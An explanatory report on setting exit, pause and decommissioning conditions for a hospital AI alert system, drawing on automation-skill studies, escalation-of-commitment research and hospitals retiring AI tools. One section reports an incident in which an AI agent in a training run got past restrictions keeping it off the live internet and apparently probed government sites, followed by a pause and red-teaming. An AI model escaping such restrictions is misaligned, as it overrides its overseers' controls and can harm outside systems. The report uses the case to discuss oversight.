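*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If nursing is similar, nurses will remember how to add up a patient's score but may be slower to see that something is wrong when the score looks normal, which a test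 of whether they can fill in the chart would not detect.

Staff can also come to depend on a system without losing any skill. In KevinMD's *AI enabled clinical data abstraction* (2026), a nurse who extracts information from patient records says an AI tool cut the time for an average case from over 30 minutes to between 15 and 22. One evening a network fault made the tool unavailable with eight cases still due. If they were average cases, they would have taken two to three hours with the tool and more than four without it. The nurse could still do the work by hand, but the evening's workload depended on having the tool. This is only one person's account, but an organisation that has cut its staffing to match the time a system saves will have too few staff to do the work without it, even if its plans include a manual fallback.

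The hospital can keep nurse scoring usable by having wards take turns using it, with one ward in ten doing so at any time. Option B's advantage over scoring is equivalent to recognising 37.5 more patients early each year, so using scoring for a tenth of admissions loses the equivalent of just under four a year. An annual one-hour drill for every nurse would lose the equivalent of 30, because it would add to nurses' work instead of replacing part of it as rotation does. Rotation would be worthwhile if, for example, the hospital expects to have to return to scoring once in ten years and nurses in practice would then recognise about 40 more patients early than nurses out of practice.

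The rotating wards would still need the second check for patients whom scoring tends to miss. They would also handle too few admissions to test whether the gain has fallen below 12.5. With 1,000 admissions a year on scoring, the margin of error would be more than 100 patients per 10,000. The hospital would have to use more wards or pool its data with other hospitals to run that test.

### Escalation of commitment

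People who chose a system are often slow to give it up, even after it meets an exit condition. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had business students play an executive dividing research money between a company's divisions. The students gave a failing division about $13 million of the next $20 million if they had chosen to fund it earlier, and about $9 million if someone else had made that choice.

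*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) reports another experiment, which compared ways to reduce commitment to a losing course of action. Participants put less money into it when they had set a minimum target in advance and would have to change policy if they missed it. Commitment also fell when participants expected to be judged on how they made the decision rather than how it turned out, and when a bad result was less threatening to them. Exit conditions are minimum targets of this kind. The other two findings suggest that a hospital should praise a manager for running a proper review that ends in withdrawing an AI system, and shouldn't treat the withdrawal as the manager's failure.

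Bringing in new decision makers also seems to help outside the laboratory. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had been replaced. The study was observational, so new managers may simply have had a reason to blame old losses on their predecessors. An AI system's new owner could have the same motive and abandon the system too readily.

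Remedies can also discourage staff from recognising problems. In *Banking on Commitment* (2002), McNamara, Moon and Bromiley studied a bank that increased monitoring or changed the responsible manager when a borrower became riskier. They report that staff avoided recognising the deterioration that would have triggered these steps. The hospital should therefore not rely on the system's own team for the figures in its exit conditions. The alert log and the sampled records can go straight to someone whose job doesn't depend on the result.

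People also sometimes stop too early. In *Escalation and De-Escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995), Chip Heath found that people set mental budgets and may stop once they have spent them, even when further spending would pay off. A condition such as "withdraw the system once it has cost £100,000" would build this mistake into the rules. The level should depend on future burden and benefit, as the level of 12.5 does.

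### Tools that hospitals have dropped

Bruce (2026) reports in *The pilot we killed* that Nebraska Medicine, a US health system, ended a trial of an AI tool whose accuracy had levelled off near 80%. The tool was for the health system's cancer registry, the database in which staff record details of each cancer case.

A plateau is a good reason to stop a pilot, because the case for a pilot often rests on expected improvement. But an accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how much work it leaves for staff. Suppose a case takes 30 minutes by hand and staff redo the one case in five that the tool gets wrong. Redoing them adds an average of six minutes per case, so the tool saves time if checking takes less than 24. If the 80% instead applied to each of 20 independent entries in a case, only about 1% of cases would be entirely correct. Staff minutes per correct record would be a better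 measure for an exit condition than accuracy. Staff at British Columbia's cancer registry drew a similar lesson from their own AI projects. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025) stresses defining problems by clear business objectives and not solely by technical accuracy.

Other withdrawals needed even less measurement. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual assistant meant to guide patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it sent them to urgent or emergency care when another option would have suited them better. Staff could have seen both figures within a few months without a comparison group. City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, replaced a commercial documentation tool with one it built itself because of security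 and privacy concerns.

Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, describes health systems dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic, a supplier of electronic records, had made redundant. The examples include fall-detection cameras at Renown, a health system in Nevada. A tool can become redundant while working as well as ever, because the case for keeping it depends on the best alternative. The hospital should therefore compare Option B again whenever its records supplier offers a similar feature, even if no exit condition has been met.

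John Muir Health in California took the opposite course. Some of its pilots had poor adoption or fell short of projections, but Becker's Hospital Review reports that the health system kept them because the suppliers were still improving the tools in response to feedback. This could be escalation of commitment or a sound judgement that the tools would get better. Without a target for the improvement and a date for reaching it, nobody will be able to tell which, and the health system could use the same reason to keep the tools next year.

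### A pause with conditions for restarting

A pause needs its own exit condition. Without one, it may turn into a withdrawal that nobody decided on, or end as soon as people turn to other things. OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026 is one of the best-documented examples, although it involved models in development, not a system in a workplace. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got past restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models.

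IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI would restart the paused training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then doing more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident, in effect withdrawing it. Training of the other models restarted on 1 October with additional safeguards and no internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

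OpenAI stated its conditions in advance, which gave outsiders something to check, but it set no threshold for the red-teaming and judged the result itself. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes an even looser version, that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Three weeks after the restart, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. These may have had nothing to do with the original gap, so they don't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, but they are a reason to have outside testers look before a restart instead of afterwards.

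OpenAI expects to pause again as other problems emerge. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would reverse the usual default, because a run would stop unless someone had made the case for continuing it. However, OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal it is still working towards.

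A hospital that paused Option B because of faulty data could set a more exact restart condition. For example, the software would have to receive data from at least 99% of patients for seven days in a row, and someone outside the software team would have to test the alerts on old cases before the chief nurse switched them back on. Setting the restart level at 99%, above the pause level of 95%, prevents the system from repeatedly going on and off when the figure hovers around 95%.

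### Shutting a system down

The hospital must keep patients safe while it permanently withdraws a system. Australia's AI standard for government agencies divides the withdrawal into planning, delivery and documentation. The standard's overview, *Decommission*, covers the entire production system, including parts that an agency will reuse, and cites the risk of unauthorised access or a data breach as a reason for a structured approach. *Statement 40* sets out what agencies must plan. For Option B, the steps would be as follows.

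1. Define what will shut down and why. The hospital lists the alert software, the screens and the data feed, and notes which of them nurse scoring could use. It also works out which records it has to keep.
2. Analyse the impact. Another department may have started using the risk scores to plan beds, for instance. The hospital identifies such dependencies and arranges an alternative that will keep the service running, including the second check that nurse scoring needs.
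3. Tell everyone affected, including staff, partner organisations and the supplier, when the system will stop, for what reason and with what effects. The hospital deals with their concerns and offers support with the alternative.
4. Shut the system down. Moving one ward at a time, and only after its nurses have resumed scoring, would limit the harm if something went wrong. The hospital also closes the supplier's access to patient data.
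5. Complete the documentation, with the final figures for each exit condition and the reasons for the decision.

The standard also asks agencies to consider a retrospective review of the system's successes, difficulties and possible improvements. The hospital should do this while the nurses who answered the alerts still work there, because they can explain things in the log that the hospital's next supplier will need to know.
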